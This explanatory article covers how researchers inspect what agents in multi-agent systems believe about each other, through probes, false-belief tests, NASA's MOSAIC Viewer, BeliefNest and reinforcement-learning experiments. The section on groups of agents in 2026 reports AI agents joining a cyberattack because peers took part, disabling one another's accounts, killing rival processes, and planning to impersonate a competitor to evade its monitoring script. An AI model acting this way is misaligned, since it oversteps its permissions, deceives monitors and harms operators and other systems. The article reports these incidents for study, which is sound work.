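# Inspecting what the agents in a multi-agent system believe about each other

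## What it means for one agent to hold a belief about another

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs that work, trade or compete in the same setting. Each member, called an *agent*, chooses its own actions based on what it observes. Those choices often depend on what the agent assumes about the others, such as where they are, what they want, what they know and whether it can rely on them. Information of this kind is the agent's *belief* about another agent. Engineers may have designed the agent to store this information explicitly, or it may be implicit in the workings of a neural network.

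### Two delivery robots

Suppose two robots, A and B, carry parcels around a hospital. When B left its charger an hour ago, it sent a message saying its battery was at 100%. Heavy loads have since drained the battery to 20%. A has received no update, so it still has B's battery recorded as 100% and hands B the parcel for the farthest wing. B runs out of power halfway there.

A could not observe B's battery directly. It had only its own camera and the messages it received. A setting like this, where each agent receives only part of the information that describes the situation, is *partially observable*. A's belief that B's battery was at 100% is a *first-order belief*, something A believes about B. A may also hold a *second-order belief*, which is a belief about what B believes. For instance, A might think B believes that A's battery is low, and so expect B to volunteer for the long trips.

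The actual charge, 20%, is the *ground truth*, the value that a measurement, simulator or game engine records. For a second-order belief, such as A's belief about what B believes, the ground truth is B's actual belief, so checking A's belief means looking inside B as well as A.

A technician has a screen that displays what each robot believes about the other, and what it shows is the *readout*. A believes B's charge is 100% when it is really 20%, and that gap is A's *belief error*. If the screen has room for only two digits and shows 10%, the gap between that 10% and A's 100% is the tool's *readout error*. These two large errors nearly cancel, so a technician who compares the screen with B's real charge will see 10% against 20% and wrongly conclude that A has a fairly good idea of B's condition.

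A's belief can also be compared with two figures besides the ground truth. One is B's own estimate of its battery level, which might be 35% if its sensor is worn. The other is the estimate that A's evidence supported. If A knew when B had left the charger, and knew that these robots normally use about 40 points of charge an hour, it should have estimated something like 60%.

| Figure for B's battery | Value | Origin |
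|---|---|---|
| Actual charge | 20% | An outside meter |
| B's own value for itself | 35% | B's worn sensor |
| Value that A's evidence supported | 60% | An hour-old message, less normal use |
| A's belief | 100% | The same message, never updated |
| Readout | 10% | A screen that drops the last digit |

These comparisons lead to different repairs. A's belief is 80 points from B's actual charge, and this error strands the parcel. It is 65 points from B's own value; a fresh message from B would have closed this gap but still left A wrong by 15. It is 40 points from what A's evidence supported, and only those 40 points are a fault in A's reasoning. If B had sent its message a minute ago, just before a battery cell failed, A would have been badly wrong without making any mistake, and rewriting A's code would not have fixed the fault, which was in B.

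In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) choose truth over reasonableness as the standard for judging the beliefs of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Their main reason is practical. Facts are easy to check, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They add that true beliefs explain an agent's success in a way that merely reasonable ones do not. They grant that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs through sound inference. The practical reason has less force for robots and games, where a log can record every message and observation that an agent received. A researcher can often use such a log to work out what the evidence supported, and it seems worth doing so.

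### What the word "belief" commits one to

A battery figure can count as a belief in the functional sense used here, provided it carries information about something and helps determine what the agent does next. *Obstacles to mindreading* (benwr, 2026) describes treating a thing as an agent as a modelling choice, usually made to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Explaining someone's quiz answer by saying that he believes Napoleon was German makes sense only if we have chosen to model him as an agent.

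Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a language model belief-like. It should be mostly accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right, and coherent, so that rewording a statement does not change the answer. It should also work the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers, and the model should use it to produce its output.

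Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that language models contain nothing that meets these requirements. Some sceptics go further and argue that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. They answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. This reply shows that a word predictor could have beliefs, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular one does. The functional sense of belief also leaves open whether a model's words refer to things in the world as a person's do, and whether the model experiences anything.

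### Where a belief can be found, and what access that takes

The simplest place for an agent to hold a belief about another is a stored record. Robot A may keep a table with a row for each robot and a column for battery charge. NASA's MOSAIC Viewer displays tables of this sort, known as worldviews. An agent built on a language model may keep notes about its partners in ordinary sentences. To read such a record, an inspector needs permission to look at the agent's memory or logs and must know what each entry means. Even then, the agent may not use the entry. For example, A's dispatching routine might always pick the nearest robot, regardless of battery charge.

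A neural network usually has no labelled column where its beliefs can be read. It turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them in stages, called layers, to produce an output. The numbers between input and output are called *activations*. Given the text "New Orleans is in", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the final list for the last token to compute the probability of every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability. Any information about New Orleans that the model has computed and that affects the prediction must be somewhere in these lists, but it isn't labelled.

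A *linear probe* is a small separate program that tries to find it. Write the activations as h₁, h₂, … hₙ. To decide whether robot A takes B's battery to be full, the probe computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and reports "full" when s is above zero. Training consists of adjusting the weights w and the constant b until the reports match known answers on a large set of examples; the researcher then tests the probe on examples that it has not met. The probe never sees the original input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. All this requires access to the network's internals while it runs, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models, and a supply of labelled examples.

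A probe can score well for the wrong reason. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein then noticed that the test statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France." On a set of common facts, adding negated statements lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Random guessing would do about as well on an even mix of true and false statements. The probes had found some pattern that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

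The general worry, as Sean Goedecke puts it on his website, is whether a pattern is in the model or in the tool. A powerful enough probe could compute the answer from information in the activations, even if the network never did. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. They also use *interventions*, in which they change the activations and observe whether behaviour changes as expected. For example, a language model makes "are" more likely than "is" after the word "People". If a researcher edits the activations that seem to mark the word as plural so that they mark it as singular, "is" should become the more likely word.

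The expected effect of changing a belief is harder to state, because behaviour also depends on goals. If A's activations are pushed from "B is full" towards "B is nearly empty", an A that wants the parcels delivered should stop giving B long trips, but an A that competes with B for work might start giving it more of them. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that an honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with truer beliefs, but would use them quite differently.

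The remaining way to find out what an agent believes is to ask it. An *elicited belief* is one that a language-model agent states, or assigns a probability to, when asked. Asking requires only the ability to send the agent a message. When the subjects are people, economists can use payments that reward honest answers. Under the Brier score, a person who announces probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when x equals p. A person who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from saying 70% and only 70 cents from claiming certainty. But a language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

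Researchers can still check stated probabilities for *calibration*, meaning that claims an agent gives a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. Good calibration shows that the statements carry information, but not that the agent acts on them. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that in the models on sale in August 2026, the part that converses with the user did not seem to be in charge of the part that wrote code or prose. He compares it to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on friendly assurances, probably in good faith, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases this view on his own use of the models, so it is a reason to test elicited beliefs against behaviour, not yet a finding about the models.

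### The false-belief test

Psychologists met a version of these problems long before there were networks to inspect. *Theory of mind*, as Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* defines it, is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to understand that other people's beliefs and desires may differ from one's own. The best-known test of it is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched all this has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, where Sally falsely believes it to be. (In the terms used above the child needs a second-order belief. Psychologists usually call the task first-order, because they leave the child's own belief out of the count.)

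The test works only if the belief is false. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child who simply reported where it was would also have been right. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, argue that an agent can often predict others well enough by tracking which of the facts it knows they also know, without representing the contents of their picture of the world. An agent that did only this would look well informed about its partners until one of them was mistaken. Similarly, if B's battery is always as full as A thinks it is, a probe that detects A's knowledge of the true charge will give the same readings as one that detects A's belief about the charge.

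*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) built the test into a computer game. Its agents were small neural networks that moved through grid mazes and saw only a five-by-five window of squares. Each agent had a favourite among four objects, but had to visit a certain square, the subgoal, before collecting it. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly swapping places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back to where it had last seen its favourite. If the swap happened out of view, the agent acted on a false belief, and its next move did not change.

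A second network, the ToMnet, took the child's role. It was given the whole maze, including any swaps, and had to predict an agent's actions from that agent's behaviour in earlier mazes and in the current one. It was trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 others. It correctly predicted that agents would carry on as before when a swap happened out of their sight, but it treated the edge of their vision as too gradual and somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern appeared even when the ToMnet's training included no swaps.

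The ToMnet predicted the agents' behaviour without access to their activations. Its success does not show how it represented the agents, since a rule linking their moves to the squares they had passed might have worked as well. To study beliefs directly, the researchers gave each agent an extra output, trained it to report where it took every object to be, and then trained the ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* acknowledges that the reports did not cause the agents' moves; both were computed from the same internal state. Agents that saw less gave more false reports and behaved in keeping with them, but the design did not force the reports and behaviour to agree. The method also required access to the agents' internal states to supply the training answers, and the researchers did not expect to have that access outside the laboratory.

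### Groups of agents in 2026

Each agent in those mazes was alone. Companies now run language-model agents in groups, so what the agents believe about one another has begun to matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. It cites a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In their written reasoning, the agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

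Controlled evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Anthropic found that agents work together well when they can treat each other as tools, sending a request and getting back a result. They have trouble when the others are distinct, long-lived peers with goals of their own. In one experiment, three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. One planned to have its program identify itself as a competitor's so that the competitor's monitoring script would leave it alone.

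Agents that assumed the others were hostile held a false belief, because the others were following instructions just as they were. When agents recognised this, they often apologised, cleaned up and agreed a truce. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended this way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic suspects that the older models failed because they did not consistently consider what the other agents were thinking. This is a conjecture, because the experiment recorded how conflicts ended but did not separately measure what each agent believed.

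Agents trusted each other both too much and too little. In a test of gullibility, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, relying on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies were detectable in principle. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Another test gave each of four agents some facts that the others lacked and asked the group to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes and groups of other models in 17% to 36%, although a single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time. A wrong vote does not show which belief was at fault, because the agent with the decisive fact may not have realised that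 the others lacked it, or may have shared it and not been believed.

Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models lack the disposition to act on this unprompted. If an inspector asked such an agent whether its peers might mislead it, the agent would probably give a sensible answer, but it could still follow a peer that lied to it.

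## Ten robots and their beliefs about each other: NASA's MOSAIC Viewer

A robot that keeps its beliefs in a table is easier to inspect than a language model, because nobody has to decode the beliefs or ask for them. With a team of such robots, the hard part is comparing the tables. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, ran into this problem while developing teams of small rovers. Their MOSAIC software (Multi-robot On-site Shared Analytics Information and Computing) lets rovers with weak computers hand computing work to one another. The MOSAIC Viewer display helps operators find out why such a team has stopped working together.

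### Every robot plans for the whole team

MOSAIC uses *shared-world coordination*, in which no robot is in charge. Each robot works out a schedule for the entire team from its worldview, the table of what it believes about itself and the others, and then carries out only its own part. If the robots all have identical worldviews and plan by the same procedure, they arrive at the same schedule without negotiating.

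Suppose the rule is that a job goes to whichever of two robots, A and B, has more charge. A has 60% and B has 40%, so A should do it. If A still has an old value of 80% for B, A leaves the job to B. B has the right figures and leaves it to A, so neither robot does it. If instead A has the right figures but B has an old value of 20% for A, both robots do the job. In both cases, each robot applies the rule correctly to the figures it has, but their worldviews have *desynchronised*, meaning that they no longer match. This often happens because of a weak radio link.

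The real rule is more elaborate. Vander Hook, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Robot On-site Shared Analytics Information and Computing*, describe a scheduler that considers the whole timetable at once. For every robot i, task T and time step k, a variable X(i, T, k) equals 1 if that robot starts that task at that step, and 0 otherwise. The scheduler can, for example, choose these variables to maximise the total reward

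R = sum of r(T) × X(i, T, k) over all optional tasks, robots and time steps,

where r(T) is the reward for completing task T. Every required task must appear exactly once, no robot may do two things at a time, and a robot can start a task only if it has the data that the task depends on. The rewards, the time and energy that each task would cost each robot, and the bandwidth of the radio links all come from the worldview. One wrong entry can therefore change who does what across the team.

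The robots repeat a cycle of broadcasting, planning and execution, which lasted 45 seconds in a field test at JPL. Each robot had five seconds to broadcast its own state and pass on what it had received from the others, ten to compute the schedule, and 30 to carry it out. Finding the best possible schedule can take too long, so the solver stops after a fixed number of steps. With a time limit instead, a fast computer might produce a different schedule from a slow one. The solver also explores the possibilities in a fixed order, so the same inputs always give the same schedule. If two robots' schedules differ, an operator can start by looking for a difference between their worldviews.

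In the field test, cheap single-board computers stood in for the rovers. People carried them around for four hours, switched some off and blocked some links. The scheduler handled these changes for teams of 3 to 15 units. Units in a "science zone" handed tasks such as path planning to their neighbours, and some completed three times as many science tasks as they could have alone. But a rover that relies on a neighbour to plan its path will be stuck if the neighbour's schedule does not include the job. Vander Hook and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is not robust when the broadcast fails. As future work, they suggest that the robots check that they agree and switch to a prepared plan if they do not.

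### Comparing the tables

To find disagreements between the robots, operators used to open a terminal window for each one and read the values aloud to one another until they noticed a mismatch. MOSAIC Viewer compares six attributes of each robot. Each robot in a team of ten holds values for all ten robots, so the team holds 10 × 10 × 6 = 600 values.

*A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot System*, presented at the IEEE VIS conference in 2020, replaces the reading aloud with a calculation. Take one attribute, such as battery charge, and n robots. Write xᵢⱼ for robot i's belief about robot j's charge, and arrange these values in a matrix with n rows and n columns. Row i then contains everything that robot i believes, and column j contains everything that the team believes about robot j. The diagonal entry xⱼⱼ is robot j's value for itself. The difference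 function compares each belief with the diagonal entry in its column:

d(i, j) = 0 if xᵢⱼ = xⱼⱼ, and d(i, j) = 1 if xᵢⱼ ≠ xⱼⱼ.

(The printed formula has xᵢᵢ where, according to the accompanying text, it should have xⱼⱼ. Taken literally, it would compare robot i's belief about robot j's battery with the charge in robot i's own.) Each 0 counts as a similarity and each 1 as a difference.

Suppose one of three robots, Robot 3, started the day at 90% and has since dropped to 30%, but its transmitter has failed, so the other two still have the 90% value.

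| | Charge of robot 1 | Charge of robot 2 | Charge of robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 believes | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Robot 2 believes | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Robot 3 believes | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Each diagonal entry matches itself, which leaves six comparisons, four of which are similarities. The two differences, d(1, 3) and d(2, 3), are both in the third column, so robots 1 and 2 are not receiving robot 3's updates. If robot 3 had lost its receiver instead, it would have kept old values for the others, and the differences would have appeared along the third row as soon as those robots' charges changed. The operator can therefore make a first guess at the cause from where the differences appear.

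Robots 1 and 2 agree with each other, so if the standard had been a majority vote instead of the diagonal, robot 3 would have been judged wrong.

### When every robot agrees on a false value

Now suppose that robot 3's radio works but its battery gauge is stuck at 90%, while the real charge is 30%. Robot 3 believes the gauge and broadcasts 90%, and the others accept it. Every row of the matrix is now 80, 50, 90, and because the rows match, the display stays blank. Robots 1 and 2 hold the same beliefs as before and are still wrong by 60 points, but now robot 3 is wrong too. Their schedules will also agree, so the team will stay coordinated until robot 3's battery runs out.

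MOSAIC Viewer measures the distance between one robot's belief about a second robot and the second robot's belief about itself. This distance equals the belief error only if we assume that each robot knows itself best. That assumption is usually reasonable for a battery. The robot has a sensor wired to the battery, and the other robots have only copies of the sensor's readings, so a mismatch nearly always means that a copy is out of date. In a desert or a cave, an operator may have nothing better than the robot's belief about itself to compare with.

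The assumption is weaker for an attribute that others can observe independently. A rover whose wheels slip in sand may overestimate how far it has travelled, while a neighbour with a camera can see where it is. The comparison would then treat the neighbour's belief as the error. The same mistake can happen with battery levels. If a fault makes robot 3's gauge jump from 30% to 90% just after its transmitter fails, the matrix has differences in the same two places as in the table, although robots 1 and 2 are now right.

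An operator could guard against this with evidence that doesn't come from the gauge. The robots already tell each other how much energy their tasks use. If robot 3 started at 90% and has since done work that should have used about 60 points of charge, the operator should suspect a reading of 90% even if the whole team believes it. This check compares the team's belief with what the evidence supported, and it needs a log of past tasks as well as the current tables.

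### The display and a divided network

MOSAIC Viewer's designers worked with JPL roboticists for a year and began by studying what operators needed. The display shows the robots' schedules, so an operator can see which robot plans to do what and when. It also helps the operator trace a disagreement to its cause by summarizing where the robots' worldviews differ and showing the detailed values behind the summary.

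The summary is most useful for faults that aren't in any single robot. Suppose a ridge blocks the radio links between six of the ten robots and the other four. The robots within each group still exchange messages and agree, but each group has only old values for the other. If every robot's charge has changed since the split, the 90 off-diagonal entries contain 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 differences and 42 similarities. Sorting the rows and columns by group puts the differences in two rectangular blocks, which makes the two groups easy to see. An operator comparing terminal windows in pairs might pick two robots on the same side of the ridge, find that they agree, and miss the split.

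The blocks appear only for attributes that have changed. If a robot has been parked since before the split, the other group's old value for its position is still correct, so the position matrix will show no difference for that robot. The links could be down for some time before the display shows it.

### What the roboticists made of it

Twelve roboticists tried MOSAIC Viewer in three scenarios and found it faster and easier to use than their current methods. The study had no comparison interface, so they were comparing it with their memory of terminal windows. Their judgement seems likely to be right, because reading 600 values aloud is slow, but the study does not show how much time the display saves or whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

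Participants checked the summary less as the session went on. Eight of the 12 compared it with the detailed values in the first scenario, three in the second, and none in the third. This could be a success, since a summary that people must always check saves them little work, but probably none of them would have noticed a faulty summary by the third scenario. A further study could include one wrong summary among several right ones to see whether participants had good reason to trust the summaries or had simply stopped checking.

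Two participants who were not core users of the tool misread the base station in all three tasks. In JPL's field test, the base station was a desktop computer at a fixed location, with about ten times the computing power of a rover and no required tasks of its own. Behaviour that would be odd in a rover can therefore be normal for the base station. People can make this kind of mistake even if the robots' beliefs are true and the display reproduces them exactly. A label might prevent it, since both participants made it every time, but with only two people that is a guess.

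Ten of the 12 wanted to know why the scheduler had made its choices. A worldview contains the inputs to a decision and a schedule contains the result, but neither explains why, for example, robot 4 got a job instead of robot 7. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general need, since ground staff must be able to reconstruct and explain what a spacecraft decided on its own. When a scheduler weighs the whole timetable at once, there may be no separate reason for any one assignment. An operator could still require that robot 7 do the job, rerun the scheduler and see how much total reward the team would lose.

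### Displays since 2020

Later interfaces for robot teams have mostly shown what each robot reports about itself. The control screen in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), designed for an underground robot competition, gives one operator access to more than 30 sensors and statuses per robot and uses colour to summarize each robot's state. *HORUS* (2025), a mixed-reality interface, has a panel for each robot and merges the data from all of them into one small map. A merged map is convenient for someone directing a search, but it has no obvious place to show that two robots disagree.

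*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes an interface that shows camera views along with each robot's battery charge and number of collisions. Human operators control the robots and form the beliefs about the other robot. In one test condition, each operator could see only their own robot's camera feed and had to keep track of the rest by talking to their partner, much as JPL's operators once had to keep track using terminal windows.

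None of these three interfaces shows what one robot believes about another, understandably, since they were built for different work and most were designed for a person to do the coordinating. Debuggers for software agents let a programmer inspect an agent's stored beliefs, but among tools for robots, MOSAIC Viewer still seems unusual.

### Which differences change what the robots do

A display that marks every difference in belief may mark many that have no effect on what the robots do. If robot 2 believes that robot 3 has 85% charge when it has 80%, the schedule will often be the same either way. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) calls robots *action consistent* if they all select the same joint action (the same set of moves for the whole team), whether or not their beliefs match.

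Agents can agree on what to do and still get a poor result. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives the example of two agents looking for fires. Each has inspected its own square and found it empty, but neither has told the other, so each is sure about its own square and unsure about its partner's. Both conclude that they should swap places. Their actions are consistent, but they waste a turn inspecting two empty squares. If they had pooled their observations, both would have gone to a third square that neither had seen.

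In Shimron and Indelman's method, each agent considers what the other might have observed and works out which joint action would be best in each case. From this, it calculates the probability that each joint action is the best one given all the team's information. The agent picks the most probable action if its probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance set by the user, and otherwise asks for communication. With ε at 0.1, an agent acts if it is 95% sure but asks for communication if it is 70% sure. The method did better than existing algorithms in simulations, but it requires extra computation because each agent has to run through many possible histories for its partner.

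MOSAIC allows a simpler test of whether a difference matters, because its solver always gives the same schedule for the same inputs. An operator could copy robot 2's worldview, replace the doubtful entry with robot 3's own value, and run the scheduler again. If robot 2's schedule stays the same, the false belief was harmless in that cycle. Otherwise, the operator knows that the belief affected the schedule and was not merely correlated with it. Researchers attempt the same intervention on neural networks, but in MOSAIC they know exactly which number to edit and how the robot uses it. A list of differences sorted by their effect on the schedule might be more useful than a complete one.

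### A team with fewer beliefs to compare

JPL chose a different design for its next team of rovers. CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) consists of three small rovers and a base station that are to explore a patch of the Moon without human direction. Four people who worked on the MOSAIC scheduler also co-wrote *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025), which explains why the team decided against shared-world coordination. That approach has worked on NASA's Starling satellites in Earth orbit, where radio links are fairly predictable. On the Moon, obstacles and disturbed soil can interrupt communication, which would cause complex, hard-to-diagnose coordination failures of the kind MOSAIC Viewer was meant for.

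CADRE's agents elect a leader, which plans for everyone. Every ten seconds the others send it the information it needs for planning, with a copy to a "designated survivor" in case the leader fails. Because only the leader plans, the other agents' records can be out of date without causing two agents to follow different plans. In a shared-world team of four, each agent needs beliefs about the three others, which makes 12 beliefs per attribute across the team. With a leader, planning requires only the leader's three, plus the survivor's three as a reserve.

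The leader's beliefs can still be wrong. If it has an old value for a rover's battery, it may assign that rover a task that the rover cannot complete. The rover checks the task against its own state before starting and refuses if necessary, and the leader then makes a new plan. The leader therefore usually finds out when a wrong belief affects the plan, and the two schedules don't differ unnoticed. Like MOSAIC Viewer, though, CADRE assumes that each robot knows its own state, so a rover with a stuck battery gauge would accept the task.

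Rabideau and colleagues also concede that a delayed message can leave rovers acting without coordination for a while. If one rover fails during a joint task, the leader has to tell the others to stop, and they carry on until the order arrives. The researchers suspect that no design can avoid this when messages take time. None of this has been tested on the Moon yet. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) gives late 2026 as the planned launch date for IM-3, the mission that will carry the rovers. *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that the head of Intuitive Machines, the company behind the mission, was still describing it as a priority in mid-November, so it had probably not yet flown.

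### Beliefs about beliefs

Each robot in a shared-world team acts as though the others' worldviews were the same as its own, without storing any beliefs about those worldviews. When robot A leaves a job to robot B, it relies on B having reached the same schedule, which works only if B had the same inputs. Desynchronisation makes this second-order assumption false. A robot that tracked the others' beliefs might notice that B had missed the last broadcast and do the job itself.

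The number of such beliefs grows quickly. With ten robots there are 10 × 9 = 90 first-order beliefs for each attribute, since each robot has a belief about each of the nine others. A second-order belief is what A believes that B believes about C. There are ten choices for A, nine for B and nine for C, since C can be A but not B. That makes 810 second-order beliefs per attribute, or 4,860 for six attributes, and there are 7,290 third-order beliefs per attribute. An operator could not take in a plain matrix of that size.

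Second-order beliefs would be easier to check in one respect, because an operator can read B's worldview from its memory. A faulty gauge in B wouldn't affect the check, which concerns only what B believes.

*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) runs inside the block-building game Minecraft and stores nested beliefs explicitly. One region of the game world serves as reality. Each agent has a separate region, a simulator that represents the world as that agent believes it to be. The figures in that simulator can have simulators of their own, which represent what the agent believes the others believe, and so on.

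At each update, the program works out what every agent can see. It updates those things in the agent's simulator and leaves everything else unchanged. It then uses the updated beliefs to repeat the process at the next level, from the viewpoint of each figure. A simulator that receives these updates is in *follow mode*. In *control mode* it stops receiving them, and its figures can act out a hypothetical future without affecting reality. A language model can write the small programs that move the figures, based on a description of that simulator's contents.

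Sagara and colleagues tested this on a version of the Sally-Anne task in which Anne moves a diamond from the left box to the right box while an observer watches. In the standard setup, Sally had gone behind a wall, so the observer's model of her beliefs still placed the diamond in the left box. When the language model GPT-4o had to make the simulated Sally fetch a diamond, she opened the left box. In another setup, the observer could see that Sally had a view of Anne, and the simulated Sally opened the right box.

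In the remaining setup, Sally could again see Anne, but the observer could not see where Sally had gone. The observer still believed that Sally thought the diamond was on the left, although Sally knew it was on the right. This belief was false, but it was the expected result because it followed from what the observer had seen. A designer who compared it only with Sally's actual belief would look for a fault that did not exist. A human observer might have been less sure, but BeliefNest had to put the diamond in one box or the other, so the result does not show that the observer didn't know where Sally was.

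A longer story required a third level. An ice cream seller tells John and Mary that he will stay in one place. After Mary leaves, he tells John that he is moving, and on the way he meets Mary and tells her too. John does not know about that meeting. The question is what the observer thinks John thinks Mary believes. Sagara and colleagues report that Mary went to the new location in the observer's third-order simulator, and they count this as the expected result. This is puzzling because, by their own account, John is unaware of the meeting, so he should expect Mary to go to the old place. Either the report contains an error or the simulator gave the wrong answer, and it is hard to count this example as a success for third-order beliefs without knowing which.

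Even the Sally-Anne results are better evidence about the bookkeeping than about how well an agent would use it. The program copies whatever is visible and keeps earlier beliefs about everything else, which is nearly all the task requires, and the observer never had to act on its prediction. Keeping old beliefs about unseen things works for a diamond in a box but badly for a battery, which drains while nobody is watching. A robot that updated its beliefs this way would repeat the mistake of the hospital robot that still believed its partner's battery was at 100%.

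Running a simulated world for every point of view also takes computation. One simulator covers all the attributes of all the agents, so ten agents would need ten simulators for their own beliefs, 90 for their beliefs about one another's, and 810 at the next level. BeliefNest can add and remove simulators as it runs, so a designer can build only the few needed for a particular decision.

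## Decoding a partner's goal from a trained network

In MOSAIC and BeliefNest, a designer chose where each belief is stored. When an agent is trained by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error, guided by a numerical reward), its designers choose the reward and the size of the network, but they don't assign beliefs a place in it. Training sets the network's weights, so anything the agent learns about where a partner is heading has to be decoded from its activations.

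Matiisen, Labash and colleagues used linear probes to look for a partner's goal in the networks of three agents that had to divide three places among themselves, in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018). They extended the work in a 2022 paper with the same title. The experiment is small and old, but it included a control that is easy to leave out.

### Three agents and three landmarks

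The agents move about on a flat surface with three numbered landmarks. They do best if each ends up at a different landmark, but nobody assigns the landmarks and the agents cannot send messages. At every step the team pays a cost

cost = Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ + c,

where dᵢⱼ stands for how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions. The reward is the negative of this cost. Only the nearest agent to each landmark counts, so two agents at the same landmark gain nothing from the second one and leave another landmark uncovered.

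At each step an agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position (two each), the positions of the landmarks relative to itself (six) and the positions of the other two agents relative to itself (four). It does not observe the others' velocities and has no memory, so it has to use the current observation alone to judge where they are going. These numbers pass through two hidden layers of 128 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network then produces five numbers, four of which push the agent up, down, left and right, while the fifth does nothing.

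The training method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives each agent a second network, called a critic, that estimates how good an action is from the observations and actions of all three agents. The critic guides training but is not used afterwards, when each agent has only its own 14 numbers. After 100,000 practice episodes, the researchers froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes, each 25 steps long.

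### Predicting where the partner will end up

Each probe takes the 128 activations of one layer in the observing agent and scores each landmark. The highest-scoring landmark is the probe's prediction of which one the observed agent covers at the last step. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 25 steps to track accuracy through the episode. They did this for all nine combinations of observing and observed agent, including each agent with itself, much as MOSAIC Viewer compares every robot's belief about every robot.

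In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, probes on an agent's first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and accuracy rose over the episode. The 2018 version of the paper reported 50% to 70%. Probes on the second layer were less accurate, and probes on the raw observation or the five output numbers stayed close to 33%. An agent's own final landmark was generally easier to decode than another agent's, as expected, since its own plan drives its movements.

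The early steps are more interesting because by the end of an episode the partner is usually at or near its landmark, so decoding its goal is hardly prediction. At the first step the partner has barely moved, yet the probes already beat chance. The researchers suggest that the agents may simply assume everyone goes to the nearest landmark.

### Why the raw observation matters

Everything in the first layer comes from those 14 numbers, so the observation contains at least as much information about the partner as the layer does. If the probes had done equally well on both, their success on the layer would not have been evidence that the network had computed anything, because the probes could have decoded the partner's goal from the positions alone.

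The reason that they fail on the observation is a matter of geometry. Let p be the partner's position and l₁ and l₂ the positions of two landmarks. The partner is nearer to the first landmark when |p − l₁|² < |p − l₂|², which simplifies to

2p · (l₂ − l₁) < |l₂|² − |l₁|².

Comparing the partner's distances to two landmarks requires multiplying the partner's coordinates by the landmarks' coordinates and squaring the latter. A linear probe on the coordinates can only multiply each one by a fixed weight and add up the results, so it cannot make this comparison in general, however much training data it has. The network's hidden units can approximate the comparison because they set negative sums to zero, which makes their response nonlinear. A linear probe that succeeds on the hidden layer therefore relies on computation the network has already done.

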